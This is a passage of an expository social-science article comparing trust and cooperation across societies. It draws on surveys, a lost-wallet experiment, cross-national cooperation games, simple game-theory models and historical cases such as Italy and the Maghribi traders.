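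Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with weaker civic norms and in those with a weaker rule of law, and each measure predicted it even after accounting for the other. Punishment of free riders was harsher where civic norms were stronger, but it was not clearly related to the rule of law.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that courts and informal punishment support each other. People who trust the courts may see less need for private revenge, and those who agree that cheating is wrong have less reason to punish people who contribute. If this is right, giving people more power to punish each other will help least where courts are weakest, although people there most need an alternative to them.

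The evidence for this conclusion is only suggestive. The analysis includes thousands of punishment decisions, but they come from students in 16 cities across only 15 countries, with one city per country except in Switzerland. Countries with a weak rule of law also differ from others in wealth, political history and much else. There are also exceptions, such as Turkey. In Balliet and Van Lange's data, Turks condemn cheating more strongly than people in any other country, yet students in Istanbul contributed little and often punished cooperators.

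Informal punishment can also work without courts, as it does among the Turkana. They discuss each case before punishing anyone, which may make it harder for one person to punish a cooperator out of spite or suspicion. The students in the 16 cities could not discuss whom to punish.

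## How much do trust and cooperation differ between societies?

Surveys reach far more people than the experiment on antisocial punishment, which covered only students. Most of what researchers know about trust in different countries comes from one question, which the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann formulated in 1948. Respondents say either that most people can be trusted or that you need to be very careful with others. The World Values Survey, a series of national polls that began in 1981, made the question standard.

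The share of people who say that most people can be trusted varies enormously between countries. Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026), in *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, cite survey figures that put Denmark highest, at 73.9 per cent, and Colombia fifth-lowest, at 4.5 per cent. If the question means the same thing everywhere, a Dane is about 16 times as likely as a Colombian to trust people in general. In the survey's 2017–2022 round, the share was about 63 per cent in China, 37 per cent in the United States, and below 3 per cent in Albania and Zimbabwe.

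### Who are "most people"?

The standard survey question on trust asks whether most people can be trusted, and someone who says yes may be thinking of strangers, or only of neighbours and colleagues. In 2011 Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel used newer questions from the World Values Survey to find out which. These ask separately about trust in people the respondent knows, such as family and neighbours, and trust in people they have just met or who have a different religion or nationality. If answers to the standard question rise and fall mainly with trust in the second group, respondents probably have strangers in mind.

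This was the case in 41 of 51 countries. But people in rich countries were thinking of a wider circle of people, and those in countries with a Confucian tradition were thinking of a much narrower one. Some countries' rankings changed a lot when the researchers adjusted for this difference. China's high figure therefore doesn't show that people there trust strangers more than Americans do.

Lin and Gelfand raise a broader objection in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?* (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They argue that the standard question measures belief in the good character of people in general, and that this is a Western form of trust. In other societies, people may rely on close, long-term relationships in which everyone has good reason to behave well. They can then cooperate confidently without thinking that most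 people are trustworthy, but their society would still score low on trust in the survey.

To test for bias, Lin and Gelfand compared five measures of trust with features typical of Western societies. Two of the measures come from games. In the trust game, one player sends money to a stranger, the experimenter multiplies it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures trust. These are the correlations across countries:

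| Measure of trust | Countries | Correlation with quality of institutions | Correlation with individualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most people can be trusted" | 69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| "People have only the best intentions" | 77 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Two imagined situations involving strangers | 100 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Amount sent in the trust game | 35 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Amount given in a prisoner's dilemma | 42 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

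Trust was also slightly higher in countries whose culture resembles that of the United States, with an average correlation of 0.16. Lin and Gelfand conclude that the usual measures favour Western societies. But an unbiased measure could produce the same correlations. If good courts and honest officials make it safer to rely on strangers, people in countries that have them really will trust strangers more.

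Answers to the standard question are about twice as strongly correlated with institutions and individualism as any other measure. They may reflect something besides trust in strangers, such as how well people think their country works. But the games may also have weaker correlations because they measure trust less precisely.

### Do people return lost wallets?

In 2019 Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd reported an experiment that measured behavior instead of relying on survey answers. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets to employees at banks, hotels, post offices and other institutions in 40 countries, said they had found them in the street, and left. Each wallet was transparent and contained a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's name and email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers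 recorded whether anyone emailed the owner.

An employee who writes the email gives up a little time to help a stranger who will probably never return the favour. About 40 per cent of employees wrote it when the wallet had no money in it, and 51 per cent when it did, even though they could have kept the money. The rate varied much more between countries, from 14 per cent in China to 76 per cent in Switzerland.

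In a 2025 paper, Tannenbaum and the same colleagues compared these rates with surveys. Employees were much more likely to contact the owner in countries where more people say that most people can be trusted. This is good evidence that the survey question measures something real, because the employees didn't know they were taking part in a study.

Yet the wallet experiment may have a cultural bias of its own, because it counts only emails to the owner. When Chinese researchers repeated it in China in 2023, they also checked what had happened to the wallets. Few employees had emailed the owner, but most had kept the wallet safe. China ranks near the top on the survey question and at the bottom on wallets, and both positions are probably misleading.

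### Do people cooperate more in some societies than in others?

Experimenters can measure impersonal cooperation, or costly cooperation with strangers, more directly by having people play games for money. The two largest comparisons of this kind reach opposite conclusions.

Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, pooled 1,506 studies from 70 societies, in which people played public goods games and similar games with strangers. After adjusting for ten features of the studies, they found very little difference between societies. None of the factors in their 17 preregistered hypotheses, including the rule of law, religion, trust and collectivism, explained any of the variation. They found the same when they compared 41 American states. They concluded that earlier research may have exaggerated how much modern societies differ.

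Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, instead put the same choice to 50,339 people in 125 countries, as part of the Gallup World Poll. The samples represented each country's population aged 15 and over. Interviewers told participants that they might be paired with someone else from their country, and offered them two options. In the American version, the amounts were these:

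| | The other person takes $70 | The other person takes $100 |
|---|---|---|
| You take $70 | You get $70, and $400 goes to a climate charity | You get $70 |
| You take $100 | You get $100 | You get $100 |

Taking $70 counts as cooperation. Worldwide, 69 per cent of people chose it, but the rate ranged from 28 per cent in Egypt to 91–92 per cent in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. The donation requires both people in a pair to cooperate, so a random pair would succeed about 8 per cent of the time in Egypt and 84 per cent in the most cooperative countries.

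Egypt was an extreme case. More than half of participants cooperated in 121 of the 125 countries. The average cooperation rate was 56 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, 62 per cent in North Africa and the Middle East, and 83 per cent in Western Europe. The spread between countries was four times as large as chance alone would produce with a few hundred participants per country.

People cooperated more in richer countries. The correlation between a country's cooperation rate and the logarithm of its income per head was 0.62. Countries with a cooperation rate 12 points higher had, on average, 93 per cent more income per head. This gap fell to 21 per cent after Andre and colleagues adjusted for continent, climate, geography and genetic diversity. Within countries, richer regions also had higher cooperation rates, but the relationship was much weaker.

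None of this shows that cooperation makes countries rich. Wealth may make it easier for people to cooperate, or wealth and cooperation may both depend on something else, such as institutions or family structure.

### Why might the pooled studies miss real differences?

Experimenters in different countries have rarely used the same game. Spadaro and colleagues pooled studies that differed in group size, in how much players earned, and in whether players could talk to or punish each other. They adjusted for such features statistically, but this works only if each feature affects people in much the same way everywhere.

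The 16-city experiment gives reason to doubt that. Punishment raised contributions a lot in Melbourne but hardly at all in Dnipropetrovsk, so no single adjustment for punishment would make results from the two cities comparable.

The samples could also hide differences. About 85 per cent of the pooled studies used mostly students, who may resemble each other across countries more than the wider populations do, and about 80 per cent took place in Western countries. But sampling probably isn't the main explanation. When Andre and colleagues looked only at people aged 35 or under with at least a secondary education, their cooperation rates were related to other national measures much as before, and were still unrelated to the estimates from the pooled studies.

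### Does a climate donation measure cooperation?

Andre and colleagues avoided these problems by using a single game, but their game is unusual. Almost all the benefit of cooperating goes to people outside the game, and how much a player values that benefit depends on how much they care about climate change.

Suppose a player values the $400 donation as much as an extra v dollars for themselves. Cooperating costs $30 and pays off only if the other person cooperates too. If the player thinks this will happen with probability p, cooperating is worthwhile when

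pv > 30.

Someone who values the donation at less than $30 should take the $100 whatever the other player does. If both players value it that little, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because each prefers $100 to $70 and a donation. If both value it at more than $30, the game is a stag hunt, in which each should cooperate only if confident enough that the other will too.

The result therefore depends on both concern for the climate and trust. Someone who knows that 92 per cent of people in their country cooperate should cooperate if the donation is worth at least $33 to them. If only 28 per cent cooperate, it would have to be worth at least $107. Egyptians might cooperate less than Swedes because they care less about climate donations, because they expect less cooperation from each other, or both.

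Two details suggest that concern for the climate matters. Participants made their choice just after answering questions about climate change. Cooperation was also higher in countries where more people think that others should try to fight global warming. That correlation was about 0.38, almost as strong as the correlation with trust (0.42).

Another problem with comparing rich and poor countries is that Andre and colleagues adjusted the amounts for differences in prices, but not in income. Thirty dollars is almost four days' income for someone who lives on $3,000 a year, but less than a fifth of a day's income for someone who lives on $60,000. Cooperating was therefore a much larger sacrifice in poor countries, which could account for part of the link with income. Within countries, too, people who cooperated had incomes about 25 per cent higher than those who didn't.

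Andre and colleagues chose a climate charity because they wanted to measure cooperation that mainly helps distant strangers. Their results may not show how people would treat a stranger whose car has broken down, or a business partner they have just met.

### How large are the differences likely to be?

If the climate donation explained all of the differences, they should disappear in a game about money. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports such a game, played online by 18,411 people. Each player had ten units and could give any number to a partner, who received double. This is the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, except that players could choose how much to give. Each unit was worth two and a half minutes' pay at the average wage in the player's country, which made the sacrifice more comparable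 between rich and poor countries.

On average, people gave 41.5 per cent of their units. Japan had the lowest average, at 33.8 per cent, and Bolivia the highest, at 49.5 per cent. These figures show how much people gave, not how many people cooperated, so we cannot compare the width of the range directly with that of the climate game. But the order of the countries also changed:

| Country | Climate game: people who cooperated | Money game: average share given |
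|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 28% | 41.3% |
| Sweden | 91–92% | 45.2% |
| Taiwan | 91–92% | 43.2% |

Egypt had the lowest rate in the climate game but was almost exactly average in the money game. Part of the reason may be that the Egyptians who played online were unusually young, with an average age of 29. Results from the money game don't closely match answers to the survey question either. Colombians gave 43.7 per cent of their units, almost as much as Finns, who gave 45.1 per cent, although very few Colombians say that most people can be trusted.

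Most of the choices in the money game were hypothetical. Romano and colleagues checked whether this mattered by paying some participants in Brazil, India and Poland, and found no clear difference. Stakes were low in the climate game too. One of the 114 countries where payment was possible would be drawn, and one in ten participants there would be paid. Each person's chance of payment was about one in 1,100, so cooperating cost less than three cents on average.

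To check that the climate game measures cooperation in general, Andre and colleagues compared its results with other national data. The table shows the average difference that went with a cooperation rate one standard deviation, or about 12 points, higher:

| Other measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| People fully vaccinated against COVID-19 | 9.4 percentage points more |
| Blood donations per 1,000 people | 9.9 more |
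| Cooperation between workers and employers, as rated by executives | 0.18 standard deviations more |
| Cooperation in the 16-city experiment (13 countries) | 0.77 standard deviations more, but not statistically significant |
| Cooperation in the money game of Romano and colleagues (42 countries) | 0.26 standard deviations more |
| Cooperation in the studies pooled by Spadaro and colleagues (65 countries) | No clear difference |

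The first two results are weaker evidence than they look because the comparisons did not adjust for income, and rich countries had better access to vaccines and have better blood services. The money game is a better check because it has nothing to do with the climate. Results in the two games are related, but the climate game accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the money game.

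The estimates from the pooled studies, however, match the results of neither the climate game nor the money game. This suggests they are too imprecise to rank countries, and that the small variation among them is not strong evidence that countries are alike. Countries probably differ in how readily people cooperate with strangers, but by less than the range of 28 to 92 per cent suggests. A country's exact position depends heavily on which game is used.

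### What do societies have in common?

Romano and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to see whether people favour their own nation. Each person made 12 choices, each with a different partner, who was from the same country, another country or an undisclosed one. People gave more to partners from their own country in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. It was usually small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference did not depend on the quality of a country's institutions, its religion or its family traditions, and it was similar in culturally distant countries.

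The favouritism seems to come from goodwill towards compatriots rather than hostility to foreigners. People also expected compatriots to give more, which may be partly why they gave them more. Reputation does not seem to explain the favouritism, which was just as strong when choices were private. In half of the choices, participants knew that their decisions would appear online under a pseudonym, and they gave more to everyone. In the climate game, everyone's partner was from their own country, so its results may overstate how willing people are to cooperate with foreigners.

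Malthouse and colleagues studied a different problem, in which people can protect themselves instead of contributing to protection for everyone. Governments face this choice when they decide whether to cut emissions or build sea walls. The researchers recruited 7,504 students in 34 countries to play a game in groups of four. Two members of each group started with 120 units and two with 80. Over ten rounds, each could pay towards a public solution, which cost 160 units and protected everyone, or a private one, which cost 60 and protected only the buyer. Anyone without protection at the end lost all their remaining units.

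Each group started with 400 units. It would keep 240 if it paid only for the public solution, and 160 if all four members bought private protection. Groups kept an average of 86. About 61 per cent of groups paid for the public solution, but in four out of five of these, at least one member had also bought private protection, which turned out to be unnecessary.

Richer players bought private protection more often than poorer ones in all 34 countries (62 per cent versus 32 per cent overall). It made no difference whether they had earned their larger starting sum in a test or won it in a lottery. Inequality increased in every country, partly because poorer players were more likely to end up with no protection.

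Culture made some difference. Groups were more likely to reach the public solution in countries where people value harmony, and less likely where they value hierarchy. But the same two things helped groups almost everywhere. One was having more conditional cooperators, whom Malthouse and colleagues identified by checking whether a player's contributions followed what the others gave in the previous round. Each additional conditional cooperator was associated with 56 per cent higher odds of reaching the public solution, and the relationship was positive in every country except Senegal.

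Larger first-round contributions also predicted success. Each extra unit that a group contributed in that round was associated with about 11 per cent higher odds, and this figure varied only between 10 and 13 per cent across countries. Part of the effect is arithmetic, since every early unit brings the group closer to 160. The amount people gave in the first round varied much more between countries, and a country's average first-round contribution had a correlation of 0.90 with its success rate.

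## How can the same game produce high trust and low trust?

In the game about public and private protection, groups that gave more in the first round were more likely to succeed, whatever country they were in. Whole societies may work similarly. Two societies can face identical payoffs and still move in opposite directions because one started with more cooperators.

### One game, two outcomes

In the running example at δ = 0.5, tit for tat spreads only if more than half of the population already plays it. Over a whole game, a reciprocator, who plays tit for tat, earns 4 against another reciprocator and −1 against a defector. A defector earns 3 against a reciprocator and 0 against another defector. If a share x of the population reciprocates and the rest always defect, reciprocators average 4x − (1 − x) = 5x − 1 and defectors average 3x. In a society where 60 per cent of people reciprocate,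 reciprocators average 2.0 and defectors 1.8, so reciprocity spreads until everyone earns 4. If only 40 per cent reciprocate, reciprocators average 1.0 and defectors 1.2, so reciprocity dies out and everyone earns 0.

If a court makes anyone who exploits a reciprocator in the first round pay the victim 0.5, the defector's payoff falls from 3 to 2.5 and the victim's rises from −1 to −0.5. Reciprocators then average 4x − 0.5(1 − x) = 4.5x − 0.5, and defectors average 2.5x. These are equal when 2x = 0.5, so the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

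| Share who reciprocate | Without a court: reciprocators / defectors | With a court: reciprocators / defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| 40% | 1.0 / 1.2 | 1.3 / 1.0 |
| 60% | 2.0 / 1.8 | 2.2 / 1.5 |

With the same court, the society at 40 per cent now moves towards cooperation, but one at 20 per cent still moves towards defection.

The court achieves this even though exploitation remains profitable. A defector still earns 2.5 against a reciprocator in the first round, compared with 2 for cooperating. A payment of f lowers the threshold to (1 − f)/2, so the threshold disappears only when the payment reaches 1, the full cost of cooperating. Once more than half of the population reciprocates, reciprocity would continue to spread even if the court closed.

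Near the threshold, change is slow because the two strategies earn almost the same. Under the replicator equation without a court, reciprocity takes 3.8 units of time to spread from 60 to 90 per cent of the population, but 8.4 units if it starts at 51 per cent. A society close to the threshold could look stable for a long time.

The model doesn't explain why one society starts at 60 per cent and the other at 40. Its court costs nothing, never takes bribes and always knows who cheated whom, and defectors do nothing to obstruct it. The model pairs people at random, but real people can avoid strangers and deal with relatives or old friends, so cooperation can survive in small circles within a distrustful society. The model also allows only two strategies and no mistakes. With more strategies, unconditional cooperators could drift into the cooperative society and let defectors back in, so a state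 that is stable in this model isn't necessarily permanent.

Real societies also have more than two possible outcomes. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2020) point out in *The Origins and Psychology of Human Cooperation* that reputation and punishment can sustain any behaviour that requires an equal sacrifice, whether or not it benefits anyone. People have used them to enforce food taboos and even foot-binding. Groups that live close together in the same environment can also differ in what they cooperate on. One may join forces only to fight and fish, and its neighbours down the river only to build houses and hold rituals.

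### Why does distrust last?

People in the model copy whoever earns more, but real people also act on what they expect others to do. *At the Root of the North-South Cooperation Gap in Italy* (Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, a population made up entirely of perfect conditional cooperators. Whatever they all expect comes true, because they all cooperate if they expect cooperation and all defect if they expect defection, even though every one of them would have preferred to cooperate.

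Distrust can also last when it is mistaken, because people who distrust each other avoid the dealings in which they would discover their mistake. *Trust, Growth and Well-being* (Algan and Cahuc, 2013) illustrates this with a model in which two people can each invest 1 in a joint venture. If both are honest, each makes a profit of 2. If one cheats, the cheat makes 5 and the honest partner loses the investment. If both cheat, both lose their investments. Some people are always honest because cheating would make them feel too guilty, the rest always cheat, and nobody can tell them apart in advance.

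If a share s of people are honest, an honest person can expect to make 2s − (1 − s) from a venture, which is positive only if s is above one third. Below that, honest people stay out. Anyone still willing to invest must be a cheat, so no ventures take place.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of people are honest but everyone believes that only 30 per cent are. Honest people expect to lose 0.1 on a venture, so they don't invest, although they would gain 0.8 on average. Since nobody invests, nobody learns that the belief is wrong. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because people who believe that 60 per cent are honest when only 30 per cent are will invest, lose money and become more careful.

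People seem too pessimistic about each other. In the climate game, 69 per cent of people worldwide cooperated, but participants expected only 47 per cent to do so, according to the University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate* (2026). They underestimated their compatriots in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany, 86 per cent cooperated, but people expected about 48 per cent to do so.

Those who expected more cooperation were much more likely to cooperate. To test whether expectations caused this, the researchers told a random group of participants that most of the world's population considers climate change a serious problem. These participants then expected more cooperation and cooperated more. This supports the idea that pessimism reduces cooperation, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of expectations, because the information may also have made people care more about the climate.

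Because pessimism exists almost everywhere, it cannot by itself explain why Egyptians cooperated so much less than Swedes. Expectations also affected cooperation much more in some countries, such as Finland, than in others, such as Egypt, so correcting them would probably not help every country equally.

### Do people differ in what they want or in what they expect?

Societies could also differ because people in some of them are less willing to cooperate even when others do. In *The behavioral mechanisms of voluntary cooperation across culturally diverse societies*, Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023) studied students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey to separate this willingness from expectations about whether others will cooperate. The students played one round of the same four-player public goods game used in the 16-city experiment.

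Each student first chose a contribution, then filled in a table stating what they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. Because the table covers every average, it measures willingness to cooperate separately from expectations. Students then guessed how much the others had actually given and earned more for accurate guesses. They later played a version with punishment.

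| Average, out of 20 tokens | US | UK | Morocco | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from others | 8.9 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 8.4 |
| Contributed | 7.1 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Contributed when punishment was possible | 8.1 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

Conditional cooperators were the largest group in all four countries, and their share did not differ significantly between countries. But for each extra token that others gave, American and British students were willing to add about 0.44 tokens on average, compared with about 0.29 for Moroccan and Turkish students.

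*The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (Weber, Beranek and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, compares the two influences using a statistical model. The researchers first predicted what American and British students would give, then replaced those students' expectations with Moroccan and Turkish ones, and then did the same with their tables. In the published version, expectations account for 37 per cent of the gap in contributions and the tables for 14 per cent.

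Expectations therefore mattered more than willingness, but about half of the gap came from neither. Expectations also explain the gap much better for Morocco than for Turkey. Turkish students contributed less than American students, although they expected almost as much from others (the difference in expectations was not statistically significant).

Expectations about punishment differed too. Students in the four countries punished low contributors about equally, and hardly anyone punished cooperators, even in Istanbul, where this was common in the ten-round game. But only the American and British students contributed significantly more when punishment was possible. They also overestimated how much people would punish. So mistaken expectations can support cooperation, as well as undermine it when people distrust each other too much.

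In these results, people who expected others to give 5 tokens more gave only about 2 tokens more themselves. If two groups started with different expectations and then saw what people had really given, their expectations would move closer together, so the results don't show that the laboratory game itself has two stable outcomes. Something outside the laboratory must keep expectations apart, such as repeated dealings, courts or what children learn from the people around them.

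### How do children learn what to expect?

In *The emergence of cooperative behaviors, norms, and strategies across five diverse societies*, Amir, Ahl and colleagues (2026) studied 413 children aged 5 to 13. The children lived in a city in the United States, in rural Uganda, in Canada, in Peru, and among the Shuar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. They played four games about fairness, trustworthiness, forgiveness and honesty. In the fairness game, a child could accept or reject an unequal division of sweets with another child. The researchers also asked 163 other children and 86 adults from the same communities what a person should do.

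Younger children in all five societies mostly did what was best for themselves. From about age eight, children followed their own community's norms more closely. In some places, older children were more willing to reject an unfair advantage or share with someone they didn't know. Shuar children instead tried to avoid waste, which adults there also considered right. Avoiding waste may matter more than equal shares where resources are sometimes scarce, according to Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development*.

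Attitudes toward accidental mistakes varied less. Children and adults in all five societies thought people should forgive them. Children often knew they should be honest before they consistently were, so learning a norm and following it are partly separate steps.

If children adopt the norms around them, a society can stay much the same after everyone in it has been replaced. But the study doesn't show whom the children learn from. According to Boston College's *The emergence of cooperation*, the team is now comparing the influence of adults with that of other children. The results also make it harder to separate expectations from preferences, because a child who grows up among people who share with strangers learns to expect sharing and may also come to think it is right.

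### Did Italy settle into two outcomes?

The political scientist Robert Putnam applied the idea of two stable outcomes to Italy in *Making Democracy Work* (1993). Most of Italy's regional governments began work in 1970 with similar powers, but those in the north soon performed much better than those in the south. The northern governments passed budgets more promptly, for example, and gave more useful answers to citizens' enquiries. Regions with better governments also had more sports clubs and choral societies, more newspaper readers and higher turnout in referendums.

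Putnam traced the difference to the twelfth century, when citizens of many northern cities governed themselves while Norman kings ruled the south. He argued that northerners learned to cooperate as equals, while southerners learned to depend on powerful patrons. Each pattern then sustained itself, because joining a club or obeying a rule is worthwhile when people expect others to reciprocate, but relying on family and patrons is safer if they expect to be cheated.

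In 1996 another political scientist, Sidney Tarrow, objected that Putnam had neglected the state. Foreign rulers had exploited the south for centuries, and Tarrow thought that even the government of united Italy treated it much like a colony. This treatment could have caused both the south's weak associations and its bad regional government. In the model's terms, the north and the south may never have played a game with the same payoffs.

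Experiments can at least remove present differences in payoffs. In *Amoral Familism, Social Capital, or Trust?*, Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues (2015) gave a representative sample of northern and southern Italians the same games with the same incentives, and the southerners still cooperated less. The gap was not explained by attitudes to risk or by "amoral familism", the political scientist Edward Banfield's term for caring only about the short-term interests of one's immediate family. Nor was it explained by the usual indicators of civic life, which is some evidence against Putnam's view that civic associations taught people to cooperate.

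The 2019 experiments of Bigoni and colleagues point to expectations instead. They recruited students from northern and southern Italy who were studying at the University of Bologna. In a public goods game with the same kind of table as in the four-country study, 62 per cent of the northerners and 70 per cent of the southerners were conditional cooperators, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, students estimated how much people in the north and the south had cooperated in an earlier study, and the southerners were more pessimistic. The southerners were also more averse to social risk, meaning they disliked losing money through another person's choice more than losing it through bad luck.

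Southerners who move to Bologna may not be typical, but a separate study of students from Calabria, in the far south, found no difference in conditional cooperation between those who left to study further north and those who stayed. The results fit a society held back by low expectations, but they cannot show whether those expectations come from medieval kings or something much more recent.

### Can values and courts reinforce each other?

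The model takes the court as given, but in a democracy people have to want one. In *The Scope of Cooperation* (2008), the economist Guido Tabellini included the court among the things his model explains. People in his model feel guilty when they defect, but less so when the other person is socially distant.

Suppose defecting feels as bad to someone as losing 3 if the victim is a relative, 1.5 if it is an acquaintance and 0.75 if it is a stranger. In a single donation game, a player gains 1 by defecting, so this person cooperates with relatives and acquaintances but defects against strangers. With the court, a player gains only 0.5 by defecting, so the same person cooperates with strangers too. Someone who felt worse about defecting against a stranger than about losing 1 would cooperate with strangers even without a court.

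Algan and Cahuc use an example of joint ventures to show how the same game can produce either high or low trust. Parents decide whether to teach honesty based partly on how honest they expect the next generation to be, so their expectations can come true. If they expect less than a third of that generation to be honest, they have no reason to teach honesty, because their honest children would never do business with anyone. If they expect more, they teach honesty as long as they value it more than what their children could gain by cheating.

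Tabellini adds that people vote on how strict the courts should be. People with narrow loyalties gain less from dealing with strangers, so they support weaker courts, and weak courts then give parents less reason to teach wider loyalties. A society that starts badly can stay in this position for generations. Sudden optimism could end low trust in a game driven only by expectations, but it would not be enough here because values change slowly.

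Andre and colleagues found that people in countries with better institutions cooperated more in the climate game, as this theory predicts. But the researchers made no claim about causes, because institutions and cooperation have probably developed together over a long time.

In 2001 the economists Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck argued that courts can also weaken good values, and that moderate enforcement may be worse than weak enforcement. When courts are weak, people choose their partners carefully, so honest people get more business. When courts are moderately strong, people feel safe dealing with anyone, but cheats can still profit because they often escape punishment. Only strong courts make cheating unprofitable. Their laboratory experiment supported this prediction. In the model with two strategies, by contrast, every increase in the court's payment helps reciprocators, partly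 because nobody can refuse to play.

### Do closed groups discourage trust in strangers?

People without reliable courts can still trade if cheats lose their reputation within a group. The economic historian Avner Greif found an example in the letters of the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants who traded across the Mediterranean. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could easily steal from them. Greif argued that if an agent cheated one Maghribi merchant, all the others would refuse to hire him.

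This threat let merchants pay agents less and still keep them honest. Suppose an agent can steal 10 and expects to make ten more voyages. If nobody would ever hire him again, he stays honest as long as each voyage pays over 1 more than he could earn elsewhere. If other merchants would still hire him for half of those voyages, each has to pay over 2 more. Each merchant also had his own reason to join the boycott. A known cheat had little future work to lose, so a merchant would have had to pay him more to keep him honest.

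Merchants in twelfth-century Genoa faced much the same problem but, in Greif's account, did not expect each other to join boycotts. They had to pay their agents more, and they developed written contracts and courts. This was more expensive at first, but it let them hire outsiders. The Maghribis kept hiring each other even when outsiders offered better opportunities, because the threat of a boycott worked only within the group. Greif argues that the two groups developed different institutions because their members expected different behavior of each other.

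Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged the evidence in 2012, arguing that the Maghribis also used courts and did business with outsiders, and that the few cases Greif cited did not show a whole community punishing a cheat. Greif replied that many of their legal examples had nothing to do with long-distance trade, and that courts played only a marginal role in disputes between merchants and agents. The two sides disagree partly about how to read a small number of surviving letters. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the Maghribis are a poor example of trade without law, although the logic of the boycott still holds.

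The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi thought Japan and the United States differed in a similar way. He distinguished trust, which means expecting goodwill from someone who could cheat you, from assurance, which means knowing that they would lose too much by cheating. Long-term relationships and closed groups provide assurance. But people who have it get little practice in judging strangers and have less reason to risk trusting them.

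Suppose you reliably gain 2 per deal with a familiar partner, while with a stranger you gain 4 if they are honest and lose 1 if they aren't. Dealing with the stranger is better only if you think the chance that they are honest is above 60 per cent. If you gained only 1 with the familiar partner, a chance above 40 per cent would be enough. So the more people gain from dealing within a closed group, the more confident they must be in strangers before they deal outside it, and those who never do so don't learn how honest strangers are.

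In a survey that Toshio and Midori Yamagishi published in 1994, Americans were more trusting of people in general than the Japanese, although Japan had a reputation as a society built on trust. In an earlier experiment, Japanese participants cooperated less than Americans when nobody could punish defectors, but not when punishment was possible. Japan also had the lowest average in the 42-country money game.

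Alan Miller and Tomoko Mitamura argued in 2003 that the standard survey question mixes trust with caution, which are not opposites, since a person can think well of strangers and still be careful. Lin and Gelfand's objection that such questions favour a Western idea of trust applies here too. Distrust of strangers could also lead people to form closed groups, rather than the other way round.

Yamagishi, Karen Cook and Motoki Watabe tested part of the theory in 1998 by having Americans and Japanese trade with partners who might cheat them. When the risk of being cheated was higher, people tended to stay with one partner, especially those who trusted others less. After accounting for general trust, the researchers found that Americans and Japanese were about equally likely to stay with one partner.

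## What historical causes explain differences in trust?

If societies can settle into either high or low trust, something must have put them on different sides of the threshold. Researchers have proposed good government, family customs, the medieval Church, disease, the slave trade and much else. The table shows how cooperation in the climate game, which Andre and colleagues ran in 125 countries, varies with some of these conditions:

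| Condition | Difference in cooperation rate when it is one standard deviation higher | Share of the variation between countries it accounts for alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of institutions today | 6.5 points higher | 29% |
| Tightness of traditional kinship | 6.3 points lower | 27% |
| Historical exposure to the Western Church | 6.3 points higher | 27% |
| Historical exposure to the Eastern Church | 2.6 points higher | 4% |
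| Prevalence of infectious disease | 7.1 points lower | 33% |

The shares in the last column add up to 120 per cent, so the conditions must overlap. Countries with good courts also tend to have loose kinship, a Western Christian past and less disease. Nobody can tell from these figures which conditions mattered, so researchers look for comparisons in which some conditions are the same.

### Do good institutions create trust?

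People who expect the courts to stop cheats and protect their property are more willing to deal with strangers, and each deal that goes well makes them more optimistic about the next. Corruption has the opposite effect if people who see officials taking bribes conclude that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. In the climate game, the rule of law and the control of corruption each had a correlation of about 0.5 with cooperation.

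But trust may also produce good institutions, because people who trust each other find it easier to agree on rules and hold officials to account. Robbins (2012), in *A Blessing and a Curse?*, tried to work out which causes which by following 74 countries between 1980 and 2009. Some of the models compare each country only with itself at other times, so fixed differences such as geography or medieval history cannot affect the result. They also use earlier measures of institutions to predict later trust, which makes it less likely that trust was the cause.

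Robbins's estimates imply that trust falls as the protection of property rights improves from a low level, and rises only once protection passes about 6.8 on a ten-point scale, just above the sample's average. This differs from Robbins's conclusion that trust rises steadily with protection. An improvement from 5 to 7 goes with a fall of about 1.7 percentage points in the share of people who say that most people can be trusted, while an improvement from 7 to 9 goes with an increase of about 2.5 points.

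Trust also fell in countries that became more democratic, perhaps because many of them were going through upheaval at the time. The analysis had only 174 observations, little more than two per country. It also cannot rule out that another change, such as an economic crisis, damaged both institutions and trust.

The Habsburg Empire, which ruled much of central Europe until the end of the First World War, employed officials who were unusually well educated and honest for their time. According to Algan and Cahuc's survey of this research, Sascha Becker and colleagues found that officials on the Habsburg side of the old border are still less corrupt, and people trust them more. Good government can evidently affect corruption and trust long after the state that provided it has gone. But people have good reason to trust honest officials, so this finding doesn't show that they trust strangers more.

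Tabellini compared European regions that share a national government today. Regions where fewer people could read in about 1880, and where rulers faced weaker limits on their power between 1600 and 1850, have less generalized trust now. But these regions may also have stayed poorer and less educated since then, and either could lower trust today even if attitudes were not passed down.

### Do strong families narrow the circle of trust?

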